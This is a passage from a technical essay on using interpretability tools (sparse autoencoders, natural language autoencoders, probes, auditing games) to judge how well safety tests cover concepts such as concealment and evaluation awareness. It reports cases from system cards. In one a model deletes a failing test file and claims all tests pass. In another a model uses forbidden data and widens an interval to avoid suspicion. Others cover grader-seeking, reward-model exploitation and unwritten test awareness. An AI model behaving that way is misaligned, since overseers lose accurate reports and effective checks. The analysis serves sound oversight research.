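Two more experiments tested whether RACC responds to subject matter. In the first, which used sets of 100 prompts, the average of the six criteria was 52% higher with ten categories of harm than with two, while the neuron measures barely changed. In the second, the calibration set covered only two categories. Coverage fell by 10% for a test set that shared one of them and by 25% for one that shared neither. Coverage fell as it should, but a test set about entirely different harms still kept three quarters of it, so a high RACC score is weak evidence that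 the tests exercise the particular harms in the calibration set.

RACC does seem useful for thinning out a large collection. Wei and colleagues made a pool in which half of the prompts were paraphrases or harmless, and selected batches by how much each would add to coverage. Halfway through the selection, RACC had found 70% of the valid prompts on SorryBench and 67% on ORBench, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. The neuron measures did worse than random selection, finding 25% and 38%.

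### Whether a component is a concept

Wei and colleagues support the name "concept activation" with five of the first ten components in one model. They read the prompts that scored highest on each component and labeled the five as unethical conduct and deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, violence and weapons, and self-harm. The prompts fit these labels well. For example, the two shown for violence and weapons are requests for instructions on making a crossbow and a spear.

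But both of those prompts have the form "How to make a ... at home?", and the two for sexual content both begin "Explain the concept of", so the component could be tracking the phrasing as much as the subject. To separate the two, the researchers would need requests for weapons phrased differently and requests for something else phrased the same way. As with SAE features, a label based on the highest-scoring prompts also doesn't show how often a component misses its supposed concept.

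The calculation itself gives another reason for doubt. All of the calibration prompts are harmful, so subtracting their average removes whatever they have in common. Suppose an activation has two entries, one for harm and one for subject. The harm entry is 1 for every calibration prompt, so subtracting the average makes it 0, and the components describe only the subject. A harmless question about weapons would then score as high on the weapons component as a harmful one.

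The prompt that added the most to pairwise coverage was a reasonable question about how the assistant protects user data from hackers. It pushed 24 components over the threshold together, covering $24 \times 23/2 = 276$ of the 2,016 possible pairs. In the earlier experiment, the harmless prompts came from a general collection of instructions, so they mostly concerned different subjects from the harmful ones. Harmless questions about the same subjects would be a harder and more useful test.

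The top-k criterion provides the strongest evidence. With $k = 1$, it counts the components that are strongest on at least one prompt. In the model tested, it counted exactly one component out of 64 for every test set on both benchmarks, including the sets with added harmless prompts. The same component in the layer was therefore strongest on every prompt, regardless of topic, so it can't be tracking one particular kind of harm.

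Principal components also have to be at right angles to each other, but the directions for concepts such as deception and fraud need not be. Their signs are arbitrary, so reversing $v_j$ gives an equally valid component, but a prompt that scored 6 on the original scores −6 on the reversed one and no longer exceeds the threshold. A neutral name such as "direction of variation among harmful prompts" would be more accurate. A developer who wants to call a component "deception" should first test it on contrast pairs, like any other direction, and check that a second calibration set produces the same component.

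### Choosing between the two methods

| | Competency Gaps | RACC |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | An SAE with labels, and a score for every item | 100 harmful prompts and the model's activations |
| What it counts | Labelled features, across all subjects | Unlabelled components, within the harms in the calibration set |
| What it misses | Concepts without a working feature | Harms outside the calibration set, and conduct that doesn't depend on a harmful prompt |
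| Best use | Finding subjects that a large test set leaves out | Removing duplicates from a large set of harmful prompts |

Both methods require access to activations, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts cannot use either. Both add a modest amount of computation. Running an SAE at one layer usually adds a few per cent to the computation needed to run an 8-billion-parameter model.

Competency Gaps suits a release check better, because its results have labels that a developer can match to a list of concepts. RACC can't show whether the tests cover false promises or feigned inability. An assistant may hide a deletion after a harmless request to tidy a folder, and a calibration set of harmful prompts contains no such case. Wei and colleagues also tested only models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the method works on much larger ones.

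For a list of 40 concepts, though, neither method replaces labels written by people who have read the items. The developer can use a feature or probe to pick out items that may involve a concept, then have people check those items and a random sample of the rest. The sample shows how many relevant items the feature or probe misses. The test column should list the number of items people confirmed.

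### Filling a gap

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) automatically generated examples of features missing from a dataset. They did this to improve training data, but a developer can adapt the procedure to a test set. They compare the existing data with a larger reference collection on the same subject and list the relevant features that are active only in the reference. For each missing feature, a language model writes a few candidate texts from the feature's label. The researchers pick one candidate that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, show both to the model as examples, and ask for more. They keep only the new texts that activate the feature above a threshold. Showing the model the two examples produced higher coverage than asking for texts directly.

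For instance, one feature was active on questions about whom to rob. The language model used the feature's label to write a question about what to steal from a rich neighbour's house.

The final filter is risky for a test set. If every new item has to activate the feature, coverage of that feature will rise even if the feature has the wrong label. The items will also leave out any kind of concealment that doesn't activate the feature. If the developer later tests the feature as a detector on the same items, it will seem to catch everything. It is better to let people decide which items to keep and use the feature only for comparison.

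For concealed actions, few existing benchmarks are of any help, as the survey of 50 deception benchmarks suggests, so the developer will probably have to write the items:

1. Confirm that the gap is real by searching the test set with a probe and reading a sample of items. Low coverage may only mean that the dictionary lacks a working feature.
2. Write tasks in which the assistant acts and then reports, with varied subjects and wording. Include near misses, such as a deletion that the user asked for.
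3. Have two people label the items independently, without seeing the feature's activity.
4. Run the model on the new items, and record its activations on both the task and the reply.
5. Recalculate coverage for all concepts, and count the confirmed items for each.

The last step needs both the coverage and the item count for each concept. In the invented benchmark of three items, suppose the developer adds two transcripts on which the file feature averages 0.5 and the concealment feature averages 1.5. Both totals become 4, so coverage of concealment rises from 0.5 to 1. Coverage of files falls from 1.5 to 1, even though the number of items that involve files rises from two to four. The counts show that this fall is only a result of the relative scale.

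The number of items can still overstate the number of trials. If the developer runs 300 file-tidying tasks and the assistant deletes something by mistake in 30 of them, it has only 30 opportunities to conceal a deletion. If it conceals none of them, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, compared with 1% if all 300 runs counted as trials. The developer can create more opportunities by giving the assistant a tidying tool that sometimes deletes a file and records this in its log. Each run in which the tool deletes a file counts as a trial, because the assistant then has something to report.

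## Looking for concepts that nobody listed

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or Korean to prompts written entirely in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that in one such case the activations represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply began. No developer would put "the user's first language is really Russian" on a list of safety concepts and train a probe for it. Finding such a concept requires a method that starts from the activations and names the concept afterwards.

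### Ranking SAE features

An SAE's dictionary contains many concepts that nobody listed. To find the relevant ones, a developer can collect transcripts in which something went wrong and see which features are active in them more often than in ordinary transcripts. The developer then labels the top features and checks the labels on new transcripts.

The order of the ranking depends on how the developer compares the two sets. Suppose there are 200 concerning transcripts and 2,000 ordinary ones:

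| Feature | Active in concerning transcripts | Active in ordinary transcripts | Difference in rates | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 of 200 | 800 of 2,000 | 20 points | 1.5 |
| B | 10 of 200 | 2 of 2,000 | 4.9 points | 50 |

Feature A may differ between the two sets only because the concerning transcripts are longer. Feature B could be a rare kind of misconduct, but sorting by difference would rank many features like A above it. Sorting by ratio has the opposite problem, because a feature active in one concerning transcript and no ordinary ones has an infinite ratio. Sorting by p-value is a reasonable compromise. Here it ranks B first, with a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ compared with a few times $10^{-8}$ for A. Matching the two sets for length and task beforehand would remove many features like A.

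Peng and colleagues base their case for SAEs on searches like this, which produce a concept instead of starting from one. One study they cite looked in developers' training data for features that predict which of two model responses people prefer, and found that people often preferred toxic responses. Peng and colleagues also explain that an unreliable feature does less damage in a search than in a monitor, because once people have a concept from the search, they can label the transcripts for it directly and check whether the pattern holds, without using the activations.

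That check catches wrong suggestions but not missing ones, and it never tests a concept too rare to have a feature. Somebody also has to decide which transcripts are concerning. If nobody has noticed that the assistant conceals deletions, the transcripts in which it does so will be classed as ordinary. Comparing the responses of two model versions avoids this problem, but many of the differences will be harmless. For example, one such comparison found that the larger of two open models was better at archaic spellings.

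### Training a model to describe activations

An SAE can describe an activation only with the entries in its dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses sentences instead. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation $z$, and the reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them in two stages:

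1. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.
2. The verbalizer then wrote its own explanations. Reinforcement learning rewarded it when the reconstructor's output was close to the original activation, while the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the explanation.

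The second stage minimises the average squared error, and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathcal{L} = E\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{E\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. The first stage gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4, and the second raised it to 0.6–0.8.

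This loss does not require the explanation to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early experiments without the first stage, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. To check the final versions for a code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

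They also tested the NLAs on five tasks where they could anticipate what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the text. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only a little, as when Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on one classification task. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these results do not show that an NLA reveals anything hidden.

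*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations therefore contained information that Qwen did not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with either the text or the explanations, so a natural language autoencoder may add less when a capable model can read the same transcript.

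### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

In the Russian case, the explanations mentioned Russian before the prompt contained any plausible reason for it. The prompt later mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

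A second case is closer to concealment. The user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Both the explanations and a separate analysis of SAE features indicated that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. References to deception appeared in the explanations only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

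The audit also looked for cases where the model represented a task as a test without saying so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but an explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

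To measure how common this was, the researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any of them clearly referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4% (2 of 50), and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the 95% interval for the ordinary rate runs from 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% does not clearly exceed the ordinary rate.

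Changing the model's beliefs gave better evidence. When the researchers steered the activations towards test awareness, the measured rate rose on all six evaluations, and steering away from it lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rate only to compare conditions, because it does not measure how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

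On the blackmail test, the measure showed less awareness of being tested than the model's written reasoning did, partly because the measure uses only a sample of tokens. If a model represents the possibility of a test on 20 of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 has only an 18% chance of including at least one of them. Reading every token would take a lot of compute, because each explanation is about 500 tokens long and covering a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating five million tokens.

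Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the work by explaining the average of neighbouring activations. This helped reveal invented information, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented passage. Averaging made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mainly at one position. A developer who doesn't know what to look for also doesn't know how many tokens to average, and may need to try several lengths.

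### How often the explanations are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs make false claims about the text at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a general theme were true more often than claims about specific details. One explanation named a particular historical source on Korea's Joseon dynasty when the text was about Korean historical records but did not mention that source. True claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens, so the researchers give repeated claims more weight. Deleting a true claim from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak check on any single claim.

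All these checks compare claims about the text with the original text, which isn't possible for a claim like "the model suspects a test". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that an explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. For example, naming the wrong Korean source could help the reconstructor find the right region of activation space even though the claim is false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, though simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

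The editing experiments partly answer this objection. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token, reconstructed an activation from each version of the explanation, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to the activation. So the explanation had captured something the model was using, at least in this artificial case. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

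When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accurate claims throughout training, the explanations became vague. Rewarding them only in a short final phase made the claims more accurate with much less loss of detail. They also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful. Its descriptions of how Qwen solved mathematics problems improved at first and then got worse, even as the reconstructions kept improving. As with SAEs, a developer should not choose an NLA by its reconstruction error.

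It is safest to treat an explanation as a suggestion of what to test for. For example, if several explanations mention a hidden grader, the developer can define that concept, write contrast pairs and train a probe for it.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested one on a model trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle's answers revealed both the model's goal and the word. Researchers can also look at what training changed. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of similar word-game models, and a natural language autoencoder recovered most of the secret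 words from the differences.

Oracles are less suited to finding concepts nobody has thought of, because somebody has to ask the question, and the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. A correct answer would then show what the text contained, but not how the model interpreted it.

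### What a model can put into words

Methods that produce words may miss information that a model uses but cannot express. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, investigates which representations a model can report. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate

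$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change to the activation at token $t$ affects the final layer at that token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual conversion to token scores gives a ranked list of words.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the list included "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from eight to six.

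About 25 of these word directions are typically active at once. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and they carry meaningful content only in the middle layers. But they largely determine what the model can report. The researchers split the representations of various concepts into a part made up of word directions and a remainder, which held about 93% of the variance. Swapping one concept for another in the first part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps in the remainder.

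The model still uses the rest of the activation. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage and broke its lines at about the right width, although no number appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered correctly, and numbers did appear. The model therefore used the line length in both tasks, but the lens showed it only when the model had to report it or reason with it.

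If a model leaves deletions out of its status reports as automatically as it breaks lines, the lens might miss the omission while a probe trained on contrast pairs still detects it. Nobody has tested whether this happens with concealment. The basic lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and "the assistant hides an action from the user" does not. A developer would have to infer that concept from words such as "secretly" and "trick", which the lens did show in a model trained to write malicious code.

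In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional" when the model had not written that it suspected a test. Removing the directions for those words could bring out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. This is stronger evidence than an NLA explanation because it shows that recognising the test affected what the model did.

### The auditing game

Published case studies describe what a search found, but nobody knows how much it missed. A developer can estimate this by planting properties in copies of a model and asking investigators who haven't been told what was planted to find them. Suppose the investigators find 12 of 20 planted properties, along with six natural problems that nobody planted. If natural problems are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about $6/0.6 = 10$ in total, and about four have not been found. With only 20 planted properties, the 95%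 interval for the detection rate runs from 36% to 81%, so the number of natural problems missed could be from about one to 11.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model for an "auditing game". They trained the model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score responses during training. These included favoring chocolate in recipes and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective, and three found it. The successful teams had access to the model and its training data.

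Success seems to have depended on access to the data. When other researchers later gave the task to AI agents, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. An SAE of the first kind may mainly help to find incriminating documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using an NLA and an SAE trained only on general text. Agents with the NLA could identify the hidden objective without access to the training data. The SAE did not reliably help, because it had features for individual biases but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

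The NLA had two advantages. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented study. A developer auditing a real model could also start the verbalizer from a copy of that model. The second advantage is harder to reproduce, because the researchers used a layer where earlier work had located a relevant feature. Reward models did not appear in the output of NLAs trained at a later layer, and an auditor without that earlier work could easily have picked the wrong layer.

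### A benchmark with 14 planted behaviours

A single planted objective can't show how well a method works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in models based on Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

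An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Finishing a reply that the agent has begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
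| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools did not use activations. Without a helper model to write varied prompts, they did no better than ordinary conversation. SAEs helped little overall, but they did help in some cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from one in 16 runs to eight, and activation oracles raised them to 14.

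The agents often found relevant evidence but still failed to identify the behavior they were looking for. Some models cheat on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The SAE showed features for competitive programming in these models, but the agents asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. A person might have used the same evidence better.

Allowing ten guesses makes the success rates higher than they would be in practice, because a developer with ten suspicions doesn't know which one is right. The rates may also seem more precise than they are. Each tool has 896 runs, but these cover only 14 behaviours, so the rates are much better evidence about those behaviours than about others.

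### Why a planted property may be easier to find

The AuditBench results depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which learned the behaviour from documents and then received milder training not to confess it. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that learned it from conversations and received the stronger training. Problems that arise naturally don't come from either procedure, so it is unclear which figure is the better guide to how often agents would find them.

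Natural problems are probably harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a problem that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. A planted behaviour also has a short description, because somebody had to write one to plant it. The fault behind the Russian replies had no such description until the researchers found it. Investigators in an auditing game also know there is something to find, so they keep looking.

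Planted behaviours may in one respect be harder to find than natural faults, because the models in both studies were trained not to reveal them, whereas a model with a natural fault may describe it freely when asked. The detection rate for planted properties is therefore not a strict upper limit, but a developer would be unwise to assume that a search does better on natural problems.

Developers can make these tests more informative by planting properties in several ways and including some copies with nothing planted, which show how often investigators report a problem that isn't there. These copies matter because some tools cause models to report faults they don't have. This often happened when Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, and the agents wasted time investigating the false reports.

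## What developers check before release, and how to judge a coverage claim

A system card describes a new model and reports the tests its developer ran on it. Anthropic's 2026 system cards include white-box analyses, which read or change a model's activations. These analyses apply many of the methods above to commercial models and have uncovered individual cases of concealment that look much like the file-tidying example. Such cases are not enough to support a coverage claim, which must also account for the concepts that the detectors missed.

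### Monitoring activations during training

Claude Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic made available in April 2026 only to a limited group of partners. In the white-box section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model, the most systematic check is a search through transcripts from post-training, the later stage of training that turns a model into an assistant:

1. An automated pipeline wrote contrast pairs for a list of concepts, and Anthropic used them to choose SAE features. The list included concepts related to reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. Researchers added features that they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.
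2. At intervals during post-training, Anthropic sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activity in each one.
3. It flagged a transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
4. A pipeline based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. Anthropic removed the groups in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
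5. People reviewed the most concerning of the remaining groups.

The fourth step uses a language model, Claude, to separate text about deception from deceptive text. If Claude misclassifies a real case of deception, that case could be dropped before anyone reads it.

In one flagged episode, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on, which it eventually found. In another, the task required deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered this workaround. The result was a valid solution, so a check of only the finished work would probably have passed it. Anthropic was concerned that training on such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as binding.

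Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the search uncovered, but it never used the features' activity directly as a training signal. Training a model to keep a feature inactive could teach it to represent the concept in a form that later checks of that feature would miss.

The 99th percentile is easy to misread. If the calibration set contains no examples of a concept, the threshold gives each feature a false positive rate of about 1% on similar transcripts. With 40 independent features, the share of harmless transcripts that receive at least one flag would be

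$$1 - 0.99^{40} = 33\%$$

Real features overlap, so the true share would be lower, but the search would still need heavy filtering. If 5% of the calibration transcripts contain the concept, and the training transcripts are similar, the feature can find at most a fifth of the cases because it flags only 1% of transcripts.

### A deleted test file

In one training task, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test that had been passing. The model deleted the file containing that test, on the grounds that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and did not mention the deletion. This closely matches the earlier definition of a concealed action.

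Anthropic examined the episode with an activation verbalizer, an early version of the natural language autoencoders described in the previous section. Its explanations referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, and some described worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The model never mentioned grading in its text, although the system prompt stated that most of its reward would come from passing the tests. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the explanations because so many of them agree, and suspects the SAE was too small to have learned a grader feature.

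That is a plausible example of a concept that the model represents but the dictionary lacks. Anthropic could confirm it by comparing a probe's results on the activations with its results on the SAE's reconstructions, as described earlier. Anthropic did not test whether the awareness affected the model's behaviour.

In a second episode, an earlier version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer. It submitted that answer without disclosing how it got it, and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became active after the answer appeared. This supports the view that the search was accidental and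 the concealment deliberate.

The model also wrote about avoiding suspicion in its reasoning, so a careful reader could have caught this case without examining any features. Anthropic did not observe such cover-ups in the final version. The two episodes show that relevant features can be active when a model conceals something, but not how often they stay inactive in other cases of concealment.

### Two detectors that disagree

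Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in its automated audits, in which other models test Claude in invented scenarios. It first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation. It then had the verbalizer explain the activation at the token just before each of Claude's replies, and a language model judged whether the explanation referred to a test.

Evaluation awareness appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns, usually only in the explanations, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Of the conversation branches, 71.3% showed no unwritten awareness, so as many as 28.7% contained some. A developer could report either figure from the same data, so readers need to know whether it counts turns or conversation branches.

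As a control, Anthropic examined 465 transcripts of its own staff using the model for coding. Only seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%, showed unwritten awareness. The large difference between this rate and the rate in the audits suggests that something about the audits affects the explanations. However, ordinary coding is less dramatic than a scenario about shutdown or nuclear material, and Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness could be more common in real high-stakes situations.

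Anthropic built the second method, a probe, from the difference in average activations between prompts that described a situation as a test and prompts that did not. The probe was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with those from the explanations. Anthropic's four published examples come from transcripts that both methods flagged. This agreement makes the examples more convincing, but the weak correlation means at least one method is a poor detector in general. Testing both on transcripts with reliable labels would show which.

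### What steering adds

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 used steering to estimate how much evaluation awareness affects safety test results. Anthropic computed four directions from contrasting prompts, such as a simulated conversation and a real one, and subtracted each direction from the activations during automated audits. As a control, it did the same with directions for unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving or leaving.

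One of the four directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The other three and the controls had much smaller effects. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may help with misuse more often when it does not represent the situation as a possible test, in which case the ordinary results are too optimistic. Or representing the situation as a possible test may be part of how the model detects misuse, and would also reduce its cooperation with misuse in real use.

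In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi says the second explanation should not be very hard to test. One way would be to inhibit the same direction while the model reads real requests that people have confirmed as misuse. If the model then complies more often, the direction also helps it recognise misuse outside tests. thezvi also notes that steering made the model write less about being tested but had little effect on its unwritten awareness. A drop in written suspicion is therefore weak evidence that steering has removed the concept.

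In an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a similar modest increase in cooperation with misuse. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. This is mildly reassuring about the deception tests, but only if the directions captured most of the model's evaluation awareness.

Another experiment on Mythos Preview makes steering harder to use as a test of a feature. In one transcript, the model had searched for login credentials it had not been given. When Anthropic strongly raised the activity of a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model searched less often because it more often called the task unsafe and refused. When Anthropic lowered the activity, the model also searched less often, but it did the task by ordinary means instead. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the unwanted action more common and a larger one made it less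 common. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the action and its wrongness.

A developer who tried only one strength could conclude that the feature promotes unsafe actions, prevents them or has no effect, depending on which one they chose. A report should therefore give results for several strengths in both directions, and distinguish refusals from cases where the model never considered the action.

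### How the cards changed during 2026

Opus 4.6's card, from February, mainly reported white-box investigations of particular behaviours. Mythos Preview's card added the large search for features chosen in advance. Claude Opus 4.7's card followed nine days later and described many of the same methods, including inhibiting evaluation awareness.

In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 estimated how often the model showed awareness of a grader during training. Mythos Preview's card had described only two individual cases. A June card covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, versions of one model with different safeguards. In that card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions while its activations indicated awareness that the actions broke rules, and introduced more detailed measurements of evaluation awareness.

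Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses white-box analyses to check whether the behavioural tests can be trusted, and places them in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the same approach. An investigator based on Claude reads a transcript together with explanations from a natural language autoencoder, and looks for places where the activations differ from what the model wrote. Claude then groups the findings, and people review them.

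The September card lists ten patterns, including omitting a caveat that the model represents as important and representing a user's approval that the user never gave. In one example, the model wrote two strategies for a game and claimed that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no tool for running code. Anyone could have caught the false report by comparing the reply with the list of tools. The explanations at the tokens of that claim described it as invented, which adds evidence that the model represented it as false.

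The April search started from activations, so it could flag a transcript that looked harmless. In September, the investigator read only transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. Any concealment that this monitoring missed would not have reached the investigator. The September method is therefore well suited to explaining known problems, but it cannot show how many problems the monitoring missed.

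All of these cards come from one company, so they don't show what other developers do before a release. Research papers don't show this either. Google DeepMind's work on detecting harmful intent and the UK AI Security Institute's work on lying, both described earlier, measure how well detectors perform, not whether developers run them on models they plan to release. The institute also tests some of Anthropic's models before release. For example, it asked Opus 4.8 to tell evaluation transcripts from real ones, and the model was right 79% of the time. This test measures what the model can report when asked, which is useful to compare with a probe's results but does not replace a probe.

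### Objections to the Opus 4.8 assessment

An independent critic argued that some conclusions in the Opus 4.8 card are stated more confidently than the methods allow. The objection has three parts and concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is named for.

First, reading the model's written reasoning misses too much. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Explanations of its activations suggested that it was aware of a grader to some degree in about 5% of sampled episodes, and that it was exploiting one in about 0.5%. The 0.5% figure is the fairest comparison with the 0.1%, and it is five times as high.

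However, neither figure has a known error rate. The explanations covered only a sample of tokens, which lowers the 0.5% figure, but they can also contain fabrications, which raise it. Anthropic considers some of the cases harmless. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on written reasoning alone, but the true ratio could be quite different from five.

The second part concerns evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results overstate how well it will behave after release. Anthropic found that inhibiting evaluation awareness made the model somewhat more likely to cooperate with misuse and omit important information. But one of the control directions reduced written signs of awareness about as much as the real directions did, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the concept itself. The critic concludes that the uncertainty counts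 against the assessment, because either the results depend on awareness or the tool for measuring that dependence is unreliable. This is a persuasive reason for wider error margins, but it doesn't show that the model behaves badly in real use.

The third part is that the judges are too similar to the model. Opus 4.7 summarised training transcripts, and it or a variant of it also helped to investigate its successor and score the results. Anthropic tests whether Claude is more lenient when told that another copy of Claude wrote a transcript, and found a difference of only 0.1 points out of 10 for Mythos 5.1. But this test can detect only favouritism caused by the label, not shared blind spots. If two judges each miss 20% of concealments and their errors are independent, both miss only 4%. If they have the same blind spot, both miss the same 20%, and their agreement makes the result look more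 reliable than it is.

Anthropic conceded part of the first objection in the Opus 4.8 card, where it said written reasoning may not be enough to monitor a model's awareness of graders. In the September card, it adds that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessments by hiding information. Outside testing partly addresses the third objection, though the outside testers covered fewer scenarios. Neither these statements nor the outside testing provides the error rates that would settle the first objection.

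### Whether the cards report coverage

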